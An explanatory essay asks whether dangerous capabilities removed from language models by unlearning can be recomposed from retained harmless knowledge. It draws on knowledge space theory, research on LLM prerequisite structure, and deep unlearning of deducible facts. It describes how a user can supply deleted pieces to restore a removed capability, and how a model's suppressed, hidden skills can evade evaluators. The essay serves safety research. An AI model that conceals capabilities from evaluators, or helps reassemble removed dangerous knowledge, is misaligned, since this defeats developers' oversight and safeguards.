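# Can removed dangerous capabilities be recomposed from retained benign prerequisites?

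## What knowledge space theory says about prerequisites and removed skills

Large language models learn some dangerous things in training, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers try to remove the dangerous capabilities and keep the harmless knowledge around them, which is most of what makes the model useful to a biologist or a programmer. But the dangerous capabilities tend to build on that same knowledge, so removing one can leave behind what is needed to rebuild it. *Recomposition* means reaching a removed capability from retained knowledge, whether by reasoning, new learning or something a user contributes.

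Whether the model could recover the capability alone is a separate question from whether a person working with the model could reach it. The answers may differ because the person may supply what the model lacks, even if neither could reach the capability separately.

The question assumes that the capability has been removed, meaning that the model lacks it. Under *suppression*, the model still has the capability but doesn't show it, as when training teaches it to refuse a request it could fulfil. Developers attempt *removal* in two main ways. In data filtering, they leave chosen material out of the training data. In unlearning, they train a finished model further to delete chosen knowledge. A model that gives no answer after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped producing it. If a suppressed capability comes back, it has not been recomposed, because the model never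 lost it.

Recomposition depends on which capabilities are prerequisites for which others. Knowledge space theory describes such dependencies mathematically, though its founders had school pupils in mind. Jean-Paul Doignon, a mathematician, and Jean-Claude Falmagne, a mathematical psychologist, started the theory with a paper in 1985 and developed it in later books. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) complain that tests such as the SAT, an American college admission test scored from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, reduce a student to a number. They wanted to identify the exact set of things a student has mastered, because that set also shows what the student could learn next.

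### Items, states and the surmise relation

The basic unit of the theory is the *item*, which is one skill, fact or problem type that a learner either has or lacks. For example, solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients is an item, and any particular equation is an instance of it. Some critics objected that the theory blurs the distinction between facts and procedures. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990) reply in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* that one can nearly always pose a procedure as a problem, so the theory does not need to distinguish them. A person's *knowledge state* is the set of all items they can solve without help or guessing.

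Only some sets of items are possible states. For example, hardly anyone can solve a compound inequality but not a one-step equation. A *knowledge structure* therefore consists of a domain Q, which is the set of all items, and the collection of subsets of Q that could be someone's state. The collection must contain the empty set (someone who knows nothing of the subject) and Q itself (someone who knows all of it).

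The simplest way to specify which sets of items are states is to order the items by a *surmise relation*. Item q is below item r when every state that contains r also contains q, so one can surmise success with q from success with r. A set is then a state if it contains everything below each of its items. The relation describes which knowledge goes with which in some population of learners, and calling the lower item a prerequisite takes further judgement. Falmagne and colleagues give the example of a student who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court justices. That student almost certainly knows who the vice president is, though neither piece of knowledge depends on the other. In elementary mathematics, it is usually safe to treat the lower item as a prerequisite.

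Here is a small case. Item *a* is adding whole numbers. Item *b* is multiplying them, which needs *a*. Item *c* is reading the coordinates of a point on a grid. Item *d* is finding the area of a rectangle that has its sides along the grid lines, one corner at the origin and the opposite corner given. It needs *b* and *c*: read off the two coordinates and multiply them. Four items have 16 subsets, and seven of these are states:

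∅, {a}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d}.

The set {b} drops out because nobody can multiply without knowing how to add, and {c, d} drops out because finding the area requires multiplication. In a real curriculum, prerequisites rule out a far larger share of the subsets. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) describes a college placement course with 314 items, which has about 10²³ states out of 10⁹⁴ or so subsets.

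A knowledge structure is a *learning space* if it meets two further conditions. Learning smoothness requires that, whenever one state contains another, a learner can move from the smaller to the larger by mastering one item at a time, passing only through permitted states. Learning consistency requires that an item learnable from one state is also learnable from every larger state that does not yet contain it. As Doignon and Falmagne put it, "Knowing more does not prevent learning something new." The rectangle example satisfies both conditions.

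Smoothness guarantees a path from any state to the whole domain Q, because Q is itself a state and contains every other state. Deletion within a learning space can therefore lengthen the path back to an item, but cannot make the item unreachable. Consistency adds that retaining more harmless knowledge never increases the number of steps needed to relearn a deleted item. Both results hold because the axioms describe a curriculum, which assumes that someone can teach everything in the domain. They are not findings about weapons or neural networks.

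### What a deletion leaves within reach

The *outer fringe* of a state K contains the items that the learner lacks but could learn next, meaning every item q outside K for which K ∪ {q} is also a state. The *inner fringe* contains each mastered item that the learner could lose on its own and still be in a permitted state, meaning every q in K for which K without q is also a state. *Learning Sequences* (2008) describes the inner fringe as what a student may have learned most recently and holds most shakily.

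Suppose a learner has all four items of the rectangle example and then loses *d*. The remaining set, {a, b, c}, is a state whose outer fringe contains only *d*.

This holds in general and follows from the definitions alone. Let q be any item in the inner fringe of a state K. Then K without q is also a state. Adding q back gives K, so q is in the outer fringe of K without q. Any single item that can be deleted without disturbing the rest therefore becomes, once deleted, an item that the learner is ready to learn. This is bad news for a developer who wants to remove one dangerous capability and leave everything else intact.

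To put *d* further away one has to delete things beneath it as well, and those are the harmless things.

| Deleted from {a, b, c, d} | What remains | Outer fringe | Items to learn before the learner has *d* again, counting *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | {a, b, c} | d | 1 |
| b and d | {a, c} | b | 2 |
| c and d | {a, b} | c | 2 |
| b, c and d | {a} | b and c | 3 |
| b only | {a, c, d} | not a state | – |

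Deleting only *b*, as in the last row, leaves someone who can find the rectangle's area but cannot multiply, and the structure contains no such state. The theory assumes that students learn prerequisites first, so it doesn't cover removing a prerequisite while keeping the skill that depends on it. If a model did show this pattern after unlearning, we would suspect that it could still multiply or that its correct areas were lucky guesses. The structure could also be wrong, and there may be a way to find the area without multiplying.

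### More than one way to an item

An item often has more than one possible set of prerequisites. A surmise relation gives each item exactly one set, namely everything below it, and Falmagne and colleagues call this condition "certainly absurd in general". Their example is a student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns. The student may know about determinants, know how to invert a matrix, or add and subtract the equations until the unknowns drop out, and we can't tell which from the correct solution.

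So the full theory allows *alternative prerequisites*, which are different sets of items that are each enough preparation for a further item. Doignon and Falmagne call the smallest states that contain an item its atoms, and removing the item from each atom gives the alternatives. In one of their examples, a realistic set of ten school algebra items, graphing a line from its equation has two atoms, and writing the equation of a line from its slope and a point has three.

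The rectangle example can be extended with a fifth item, *e*, counting grid squares, which has no prerequisites. Someone who can read coordinates can draw the rectangle and count the squares inside it, so *c* and *e* are also enough preparation for *d*. Of the domain's 32 subsets, 16 are now states. The atoms of *d* are {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}.

Deleting multiplication alone is no longer puzzling, because it leaves {a, c, d, e}, which is the state of a person who counts squares. To put *d* out of immediate reach, a deletion now has to break both preparations. It can do this by removing *c*, because both use coordinates, or by removing *e* together with *a* or *b*. Deleting *a*, *b* and *d* removes all the arithmetic but fails, because the remaining {c, e} still has *d* in its outer fringe.

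In a learning space the smallest number of items that someone in state K must learn in order to have *d* is

$$\min_{A} |A \setminus K|,$$

where A runs over the atoms of *d*. One counts what is missing from each atom and takes the smallest count. A deletion is only as good as its effect on the easiest remaining route, and a route that nobody thought of counts as much as the others.

No ordering of the items can express this. A 1937 theorem by Garrett Birkhoff implies that a surmise relation can capture a structure exactly when the union and overlap of any two states are also states. Here the overlap of {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e} is {c, d}, which is not a state, because coordinates alone do not give an area. A surmise relation drawn anyway would place only *c* below *d*. Multiplying and counting would both look irrelevant to finding the area, although losing both makes it impossible to find.

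### A user with the model

When a skill can have alternative prerequisites, the overlap of two states need not be a state, but their union still must be. A knowledge structure in which the union of any states is also a state is *closed under union* and is called a knowledge space. Every learning space is a knowledge space.

Falmagne and colleagues defend the requirement by imagining a group of people who interact at length, each starting from a different state. One of them could conceivably learn everything that anyone in the group knew at the start, and that person's state would then be the union of all the starting states. They do not claim that this will happen, only that the structure should include that state in case it does.

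In the original four-item example, suppose unlearning has left a model with {a, b}, so it can add and multiply but has lost coordinates and the area. A user has only {c}. Neither is prepared for the area, *d*, since the model is two items away from it and the user is three. Their union is {a, b, c}, which is only one item away. Pooling can never lengthen the distance, because any item missing from the union was missing from both parties. If a test of the model alone finds the capability far off, that distance is therefore only an upper limit for the model with a user, and the true distance may be much smaller.

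Extending this from a group of students to a user with a model needs some care, because a knowledge state is what one learner can do without help, and a person consulting a model is getting help. The union of what the user and the model can each do is a knowledge state only if one of them learns from the other. For example, the model might explain multiplication until the user can do it, or the user might tell the model how coordinates work. This is easy to imagine with multiplication, but much harder with a manual skill.

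Falmagne and colleagues raise a similar doubt. If two world-class mathematicians work in different fields, a third is very unlikely to know everything that both of them know, so nobody will ever be in the union of their states. They call such states fictitious and accept them to keep the theory simple, on the working hypothesis that there are few of them. That is reasonable for placing students in courses, where including an unused state does little harm. But whether the union is fictitious matters a good deal when the purpose is to judge what a user and a model can do together. The argument from union is strong when the missing pieces are small and easily explained, but weak when each of them took somebody a career to learn.

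### Ready to learn is not yet learned

A learner must have at least one complete set of prerequisites before learning an item, but may have all of them and still lack the item. For example, the list of states includes {a, b, c}, the state of people who can add, multiply and read coordinates but cannot find the area of the rectangle, perhaps because they have never noticed that the coordinates are the lengths of the sides. If the prerequisites were sufficient, this state would not be on the list.

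The outer fringe marks what a learner is ready to learn. It does not establish whether the learner will learn it or how long that would take. Predicting speed requires extra assumptions. Falmagne and colleagues added a theory of learning over time in which each student has a constant learning rate, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

ALEKS, a commercial tutoring system built on the theory and used by four to five million students each year, provides data on how often students who are ready to learn an item go on to master it. The system estimates a student's state and then offers the items in that state's outer fringe. For elementary school mathematics, Doignon and Falmagne report a median success rate of .93 across items, from 1,940,473 occasions on which a student set out to learn one. This high rate supports the claim that the fringe picks out the right items, but the students were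 learning under favourable conditions. They chose the item from those on offer. According to Cosyn and colleagues, they also saw a worked explanation before they began, could ask for another at each new problem, and practised until they reached a set score. The lesson had been written by someone who already knew the answer. None of these conditions holds for a model, or a person, trying to recover a capability that nobody nearby has. The .93 figure measures success at taught learning and should not be read as the chance of recomposition.

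In some cases, however, the parts are enough. Falmagne and colleagues discuss an example that a reviewer raised as an objection to closure under union. Suppose problem 1 requires skills p and q, problem 2 requires r and s, and problem 3 requires p and r. Anyone who can solve problems 1 and 2 has all four skills and can solve problem 3 without learning anything more, so {1, 2} is not a possible knowledge state. Applied to removal, this means a developer cannot keep problems 1 and 2 and delete problem 3, unless the learner has the skills but fails to combine them. Facts can behave in the same way when a rule derives one from others. For example, someone who knows who Ann's mother is, and who that woman's mother is, can work out who Ann's grandmother is.

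The theory allows for both kinds of case, but it can't be used to determine which kind a given capability is. Finding the rectangle's area might be a further item that requires its own insight, or it might only require reading two numbers and multiplying them. A teacher would probably know which is true for a human learner, but for a language model someone has to run the experiment.

### Telling a missing skill from a hidden one

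Everything so far treats the learner's state as known. In practice one sees only answers, and answers mislead in two ways. A *careless error* is a wrong answer on an item that the learner has mastered. A *lucky guess* is a right answer on an item that the learner has not mastered. The standard way to handle them is the basic local independence model, which Stefanutti, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the local identifiability of probabilistic knowledge structures*, set out. Each item q has a careless error probability β and a lucky guess probability η. Let K be the learner's state and R the set of items answered correctly. Then the probability of the answers, given the state, is

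$$P(R \mid K) = \prod_{q \in K \setminus R} \beta_q \prod_{q \in K \cap R} (1-\beta_q) \prod_{q \in R \setminus K} \eta_q \prod_{q \notin R \cup K} (1-\eta_q).$$

The four products cover the items the learner has mastered but got wrong, has mastered and got right, has not mastered but got right, and has not mastered and got wrong. The model multiplies them because it treats answers to different items as independent once the learner's state is fixed.

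If β is 0.1 and η is 0.05 for each of the four rectangle items, a learner in state {a, b, c} has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.95, or about 0.693, of answering *a*, *b* and *c* correctly and *d* wrong. For a learner in state {a, b, c, d}, who would have to slip on *d*, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073. These answers are therefore 9.5 times as likely if the learner lacks *d*. That is decent evidence from one question, and wrong answers to a few more questions about areas would make it overwhelming.

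A suppressed skill resembles a careless error, because the item is in the learner's state but the answer is wrong. Suppression, however, causes failure nearly every time, while ordinary carelessness does so only occasionally. If β, the probability of a careless error, rises to 0.95 for item *d* and nothing else changes, the full state gives the answers a probability of 0.9³ × 0.95, the same as the state without *d*. Failing *d* is then no evidence about whether the learner has the skill, and asking again does not help, because each further failure is equally likely either way.

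If β rises above 0.95, a learner who has the skill is more likely to answer wrongly than one who lacks it and sometimes guesses. Stefanutti and colleagues rule this out by requiring β and η to add up to less than 1 for every item, so that mastery always makes a correct answer more likely. That assumption is reasonable for students, but one cannot make it for a model trained to withhold an answer.

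The structure can help show whether a learner still has a hidden item when that item is a prerequisite for a visible one. Suppose, with β back at 0.1, that a learner gets *a*, *c* and *d* right and fails *b*. A learner in the full state who slipped on multiplication produces these answers with probability 0.073. A learner in the state {a, c} who guessed the area does so with probability 0.038. So it is more likely that the learner can still multiply. ALEKS uses much the same inference, and the state it finally assigns may include an item that the student got wrong. The inference depends on the structure being correct. If the learner can find the area by counting grid squares, a correct answer is not evidence that they can multiply. The inference also can't be made for an item that no other item depends on, which is usually the case for a dangerous capability.

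Real error rates are not negligible even among students who are trying. To check its estimates, ALEKS adds one extra problem to each assessment that does not affect the result. In the college placement course, Cosyn and colleagues found that students solved about 84 percent of the extra problems placed inside their state and 10 percent of those placed outside. The difference was smaller near the boundary, at roughly 70 percent just inside and 27 percent just outside. Some of this mismatch is assessment error, and some probably reflects skills that students have only partly mastered. Treating each item as either mastered or not is an idealisation at the edge of a state.

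High error rates also make it hard to find out what depends on what. Stefanutti and Robusto (2009), in *Recovering a Probabilistic Knowledge Structure by Constraining Its Parameter Space*, simulated the answers of 1,000 students to 20 items, 100 times at each of several noise levels, and then fitted the true structure and two wrong ones to each data set. When no error rate exceeded 0.1, the true structure fitted best in 92 of the 100 data sets. When error rates could be anything up to 1, it fitted best in only 31, about what picking among the three at random would give. The wrong structures had fitted the data by inflating the estimated error rates. Stefanutti and Robusto propose capping the error rates at a small value. This would backfire with a model that may be withholding answers, because evaluators would have to read every consistent failure as ignorance.

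### How people establish what depends on what

The first source is experienced teachers, who are asked whether a student who has just failed every item in some set A is practically certain to fail item q as well. A developer planning a removal would want the same question answered. In the five-item rectangle example, if q is finding the area, the answer is no when A contains only multiplying and yes when A contains both multiplying and counting squares. Mathieu Koppen and Doignon proved in 1990 that a complete and consistent set of answers and the knowledge space each determine the other, so a full account of which losses block which items is equivalent to a full account of the states.

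A full account of m items requires answers to m(2^(m−1) − 1) such questions, which is 75 for five items and more than ten million for 20. One can infer most answers from earlier ones, but reliability is a harder problem. Doignon and Falmagne find that teachers answer well when A is a single item but less reliably when it is a larger set, and the questions about larger sets are the ones that reveal alternative prerequisites. Using only single-item questions in the rectangle example would wrongly make {c, d} a state, implying that reading coordinates is enough to find the area. A teacher who forgets that students can count squares will also say that failing multiplication means failing the area, and so will report a barrier that doesn't exist.

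The second source is response data. The ALEKS team built a first structure from teachers' answers about single items, used it with students, and then used the students' results in place of teachers' answers about pairs. If nearly everyone who fails both r and t also fails q, the team counts that as a yes. For subjects with several hundred items, such as beginning algebra, this step eliminated 99 percent of the false states that the single-item answers had let through. In 2015 the team was still only planning to do the same with sets of three, so the record of alternative prerequisites was incomplete even for school algebra, with millions of students to learn from.

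All of these maps describe people, most of whom encountered the items in roughly the order of a school curriculum. A pattern in who fails which items may come from the mathematics or from the order in which it is taught, and the data do not separate the two. A language model does not encounter its training text in curriculum order, so whether the same prerequisites hold for it has to be tested. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) tests this on eight models.

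## Whether language models follow the prerequisite order of school mathematics

Cui and colleagues took their questions from XES3G5M, a set of records from a Chinese online mathematics platform. The platform's users were third-graders, according to *A Unified LLM-Adaptable Framework for Cold-Start Cognitive Diagnosis* (2025). After dropping duplicates and questions with pictures, they had 4,118 questions and the answers of 18,066 students. The eight models answered English translations of the same questions and were instructed to reason step by step.

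Nobody had recorded which questions depend on which, so Cui and colleagues derived the dependencies from a curriculum. New York State's mathematics standards list 480 concepts, and experts have defined which concepts are prerequisites of others. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label each question with the concepts it requires from that list, an average of 1.07 per question. They counted question p as a prerequisite of question q if every concept in p is a prerequisite of some concept in q. For example, a question that needs only multiplication is a prerequisite of a question about a rectangle's area, but one that also needs fractions is not, because the area question doesn't build on fractions.

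The rule is deliberately strict, to exclude spurious links, but it still gives the average question 16.4 prerequisite questions. The average concept has only 1.58 prerequisite concepts, so most of those 16 questions must test the same one or two concepts.

### The prerequisite satisfaction ratio

The *prerequisite satisfaction ratio* (PSR) measures how far a learner's correct answers respect these dependencies. Let K be the set of questions that a learner answered correctly and Pre(q) the set of prerequisites of question q. For each q in K,

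$$\mathrm{PSR}(q, K) = \frac{|\mathrm{Pre}(q) \cap K|}{|\mathrm{Pre}(q)|}.$$

A learner who solves an area question and 12 of its 16 prerequisites scores 0.75 on it. The macro-average is the mean of these scores over all the learner's correct answers. The micro-average is the total number of solved prerequisites divided by the total number of prerequisites, so questions with many prerequisites count more. Cui and colleagues also count how often the score is exactly 1. The table gives their results for the students and five of the models.

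| Learner | Accuracy | PSR, micro-average | PSR, macro-average | Correct answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 0.936 | 0.942 | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 0.939 | 0.925 | 48.16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 0.862 | 0.832 | 27.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 0.849 | 0.846 | 31.07% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 0.790 | 0.748 | 20.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 0.299 | 0.353 | 8.23% |

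Four of the eight models were more accurate than the students, but none came close to the students in the last column. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is not structured like a human's, and that many of their correct answers probably come from matching surface patterns.

If a learner's successes were scattered at random over the questions, the micro-average would be about the same as the accuracy, because a learner who solved q would be no more likely than usual to have solved its prerequisites. The students' micro-average is 14 points above their accuracy, while the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini is about one point. So when either model solves an advanced question, it seems hardly more likely than usual to solve the simpler ones.

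### Slips, labels and pooled students

Qwen3-Next-80B's micro-average is within a third of a point of the students', so its shortfall comes mostly from the all-or-nothing count. For 44 percent of its correct answers the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1, which with 16 prerequisites means one to three misses. A model that gets 15 multiplication questions right and one wrong can multiply. In knowledge space theory, that miss would count as a careless error, but Cui and colleagues define the knowledge state as whatever the learner answered correctly, so every slip counts as missing knowledge. A learner who had mastered everything but slipped on 6 percent of questions would get all 16 prerequisites right only 37 percent of the time, so the model's 48 percent is unremarkable.

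An older test supports this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, wrote pairs of questions in which the steps of the easy one are a proper subset of the steps of the hard one. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two three-bedroom houses, and its hard partner adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. There is little doubt that the hard question depends on the easy one. Yet when GPT-4 Turbo solved the hard mathematics question, it solved the easy one 96.8 percent of the time, barely above its overall 96.2 percent on easy questions. Yang and colleagues attribute failures on the easy question, when the model solved the hard one, to misreading and distraction by redundant information. A capable but slightly unreliable model would therefore show only a small margin over its overall accuracy,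 even where the dependence is certain.

A correct answer from a learner who failed more than four fifths of the question's prerequisites is better evidence of a real violation. Such answers make up 1.3 percent of Qwen3-Next-80B's correct answers, 2.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 3.2 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's, but fewer than one in 10,000 of the students'. Some of them will be answers to questions with a single prerequisite, where one slip means failing every prerequisite.

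Cui and colleagues checked the concept labels on 400 questions by hand and found 317 (79.3 percent) correct. In one imperfect case, GPT-4.1-mini labelled a question about planting a tree every four metres along a road as measuring length, when the child mainly has to count the gaps and remember that the ends stay empty. On the checked questions alone, students had every prerequisite right for 81.6 percent of their correct answers and the best model for 55.7 percent. This gap is about as wide as before, so bad labels did not produce it. The check does not cover errors in the translation into English, which would lower the models' scores but not the children's.

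The students' figures are harder to interpret. Each model answered all 4,118 questions, but no ordinary student answered nearly that many. The original records hold over 5.5 million answers to 7,652 questions, or about 300 answers per student, according to *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025). Cui and colleagues must have trimmed or combined these records to get a ratio, but they do not explain how. They can't have counted unattempted questions as wrong, because the students' ratio would then be far below 0.94.

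The student results may come from scoring each student separately, on only the questions that student had tried. Most correct answers would then have had just a few prerequisites to satisfy, which is much easier than satisfying 16. Alternatively, the students may have been pooled, with a question counted as known if most of them got it right. That would remove individual students' careless errors but leave in the models' careless errors. Both methods favour the students. We can't tell by how much from the published figures, but running each model many times and pooling its answers in the same way would settle the question.

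The eight models were also not the strongest of late 2026, and the ratio is less useful for stronger models. A model that answers every question correctly scores 1 under any prerequisite map, even a wrong one, so finding out what its skills depend on requires removing one of them.

### Prerequisites in the prompt, and overlap between models

In one of two further tests, Cui and colleagues put three solved problems in the prompt before the target question and varied the kind of problem. They argue that solved prerequisite problems should help most if models organise mathematics as a hierarchy of prerequisites. Prerequisite problems changed accuracy by −0.56 points for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B and +0.50 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Problems on the same concept or with similar wording helped more, and randomly chosen problems often did as well as prerequisites.

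This is roughly what I would expect from models that could already solve most of the prerequisites, since reminding someone how to multiply helps only if they had forgotten. No students took this test, so the models can't be compared with people. Whether hints would help a model that has lost an algorithm is a separate question.

The other test measured how fully a stronger learner's knowledge contains a weaker learner's. The score is the share of the weaker learner's correct answers that the stronger learner also got right, rescaled so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is full containment. The pair of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.38. The open models overlapped more, perhaps because they share training data. When students were grouped by low, medium and high ability, each stronger group's knowledge almost fully contained that of the weaker groups.

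Cui and colleagues count a group as "knowing" a question if the group's average accuracy on it exceeds 0.5. This way of pooling undermines the comparison. Suppose the high group does at least as well as the low group on every question, which is roughly what sorting students by accuracy produces. Any question that passes the threshold in the low group then also passes it in the high group, so the nesting is perfect even if no question depends on any other. The low overlap between models still shows that two models of similar accuracy can fail on quite different questions, so a developer should hesitate to carry a prerequisite map from one model to another.

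### Asking a model what depends on what

Cui and colleagues could start from an expert curriculum, but few subjects outside school have one. Where there is none, one option is to have a language model map the prerequisites, as people who build teaching software already do.

Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, had 13 models name the prerequisites of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European catalogue of occupations and the skills they need. They scored the models' lists by how similar their text was to the catalogue's own lists. The scores were high, but they ranged only from 0.81 to 0.83 across 13 quite different models, so the measure probably rewards lists that sound right. It cannot show whether the skills on them are actually needed.

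Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *K12-KGraph*. They extracted 3,705 prerequisite links from Chinese school textbooks, had subject specialists verify them, and turned them into questions with four options, of which one to three are correct. A model had to pick all the correct options and no others. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 34.8 percent of the prerequisite questions and GPT-5.2 on 17.9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for random guessing. Both did far better at linking exercises to the concepts or skills they test, scoring 63.4 and 50.8 percent respectively.

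The task is hard partly because the wrong options are closely related to the right ones and the models had to answer without reasoning first. It may also be hard because a textbook's order is partly a convention. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to extract the links from the textbook, but the model could seldom reproduce them without it.

People who use language models to build prerequisite maps add checks on the links. In *EduGraph* (2026), models propose links and fixed rules decide which ones to admit, for instance by rejecting any that would make a chain of prerequisites circular. *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-4 to draw 47 links among 54 course topics and discards any that GPT-4 judged ambiguous or two-way. The paper doesn't claim that the resulting structure is the only correct one. Such checks catch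 contradictions, but they can miss a false link that is consistent with the others.

All of these maps, like the one in Cui and colleagues' test, also leave out alternative prerequisites, so a model that found areas by counting squares would seem to violate the prerequisite order.

### The order in which models learn

Language models learn mathematics in roughly the school order. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, the curriculum of most US states, and tested models at successive points in their training. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that models tend to learn simple arithmetic before algebra. The accuracy of fully trained models follows the school order less closely. Those that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 59 percent on fifth-grade skills and 78 percent on sixth-grade ones.

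In school mathematics, topics that depend on others also tend to be harder, so Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, built tasks with known components. One combined task is to turn "run" into "running" and put it in capitals. They followed models of up to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy threshold. Of 76 combined tasks, 54 passed it no earlier than their components, 19 passed it before one component and 3 before both. The order in which tasks passed the threshold was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This is the best evidence that language models tend to learn prerequisites first, though more than a quarter of the combined tasks were exceptions.

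But a model may learn one skill before another without needing the first to learn the second. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tested for dependence by interfering with the learning. They trained small models from scratch to add four numbers of up to three digits. A child starts with the units, because the carry moves left. The models learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the units, even when they had to write the answer backwards. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. After 400,000 training steps, the model was still close to guessing on most of the other digits. For this model, the thousands digit was a prerequisite for the lower ones. This is the reverse of the human dependence, so a teacher's map of prerequisites would not include it. These tiny models were trained only on sums,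 and a large model may well learn differently.

A developer who deletes a harmless prerequisite to remove a dangerous skill is assuming that the model builds skills in the same order people do. The model may be able to reach the skill without that prerequisite, in which case the deletion makes it less useful but no safer. The developer can find out only by testing the dangerous skill itself after the deletion.

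It is no safer to infer that a model with all the prerequisites can answer the question they lead to. When Liu and colleagues predicted how a combined task would develop in training, their predictions were much worse if they used only simple tasks than if they could also use other combined ones. A model's performance on the parts is evidently not enough to predict well when it will manage the whole. Cui and colleagues' ratio doesn't measure this gap, because it starts from correct answers and checks their prerequisites. Recomposition depends on how often a model that gets all the prerequisites right still fails the question they lead to, which Cui and colleagues do not report.

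## Deducing a deleted fact from the facts that remain

A deleted fact is sometimes easier to recover than a skill, because the remaining facts can imply it, whereas a learner can have every prerequisite for finding an area and still be unable to find it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family. Suppose a model has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but still has the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets both of these facts out of the model can deduce the missing one.

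### Rules and deductive closure

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two objects joined by a relation, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). Rules connect the facts, and the rule at work here is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. The rule would fail for stepchildren, but the invented families consist only of couples and their own children.

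A model needs an item's prerequisites to recover it, but they may not be enough. The facts on the left side of a rule are enough to deduce the fact on the right, though a model may know that fact without them because it has read, for example, that Wyatt is Camila's child. A developer can therefore use a map of prerequisites to help find which deletions would block an item, and a list of rules to help find which retained facts would let a model deduce it.

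Let K be the set of facts a model has and R the set of rules. The *deductive closure* of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing. To find it, apply the rules to K, add whatever follows, and repeat until nothing new appears. Deleting a set of facts U achieves *deep unlearning* of a target fact k if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

If k has been deleted but still lies in the closure of the remaining facts, the unlearning is superficial. A deletion set is *minimal* if it achieves deep unlearning and no smaller part of it does. One target can have several minimal sets. With only the three facts above, a developer could delete the target along with either the fact about the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father.

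If a developer deletes exactly a minimal set of facts, a user who supplies any one of them makes the target deducible again. Similarly, a single item deleted from a learning space can always be relearned in one step. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that even perfect unlearning cannot regulate what a model produces, since a user can supply the deleted knowledge in the prompt.

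Pooling is also more powerful with rules than with prerequisites. In a knowledge space, pooling could only bring an item within reach, and the item still had to be learned. With rules, pooling can be enough to deduce the missing fact. Suppose the model has only the fact about Wyatt's father and the user knows only who Camila's husband is. Neither can deduce anything alone, but together they can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. The union of two deductively closed sets is often not closed, and the two parties gain whatever facts the rules add to it.

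### The first test, on a hundred invented people

Wu and colleagues built a test around 100 fictitious people in four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They invented the families because databases of real facts have gaps, such as listing one country as a neighbour of another but not the reverse. The test's 48 rules for deducing facts from other facts all concern family relationships. They trained four models on the facts, the largest with eight billion parameters, and then tried to delete 55 of the facts, one at a time.

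The researchers compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the target fact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The other two methods train a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits, then steer the original model in the opposite direction.

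Each attempt received two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method deleted, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. Gradient ascent came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 on Llama 2 7B when recall was at least 0.8. It could delete just the target fact with little other damage, but deep unlearning of one target can require more than ten deletions. Even an accuracy of 0.8 would mean losing about 140 of the 700 facts to remove one.

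A recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because only a recall of 1 guarantees that the target can't be deduced. If a minimal set has ten facts and the method deletes eight, the target can still be deduced unless the method also happened to delete something else that the deduction needs.

The result also depends on the choice of rules. People in the invented families take their father's surname if he is in the network, so Wyatt Ross's surname is a clue to who his father is, but none of the 48 rules uses surnames. Two of the ten rules printed for deducing a child would also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. That may be a misprint, but if the code uses the same rules, some of the deletion sets are larger than they should be.

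This test is now outdated as a measure of what unlearning can do. Later work still aims for deep unlearning, but it defines success differently and uses real facts instead of invented ones.

### Real facts and likely conclusions

Outside family trees, few rules guarantee their conclusions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Together these facts make it likely that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but they don't prove it, since meteorites form craters too.

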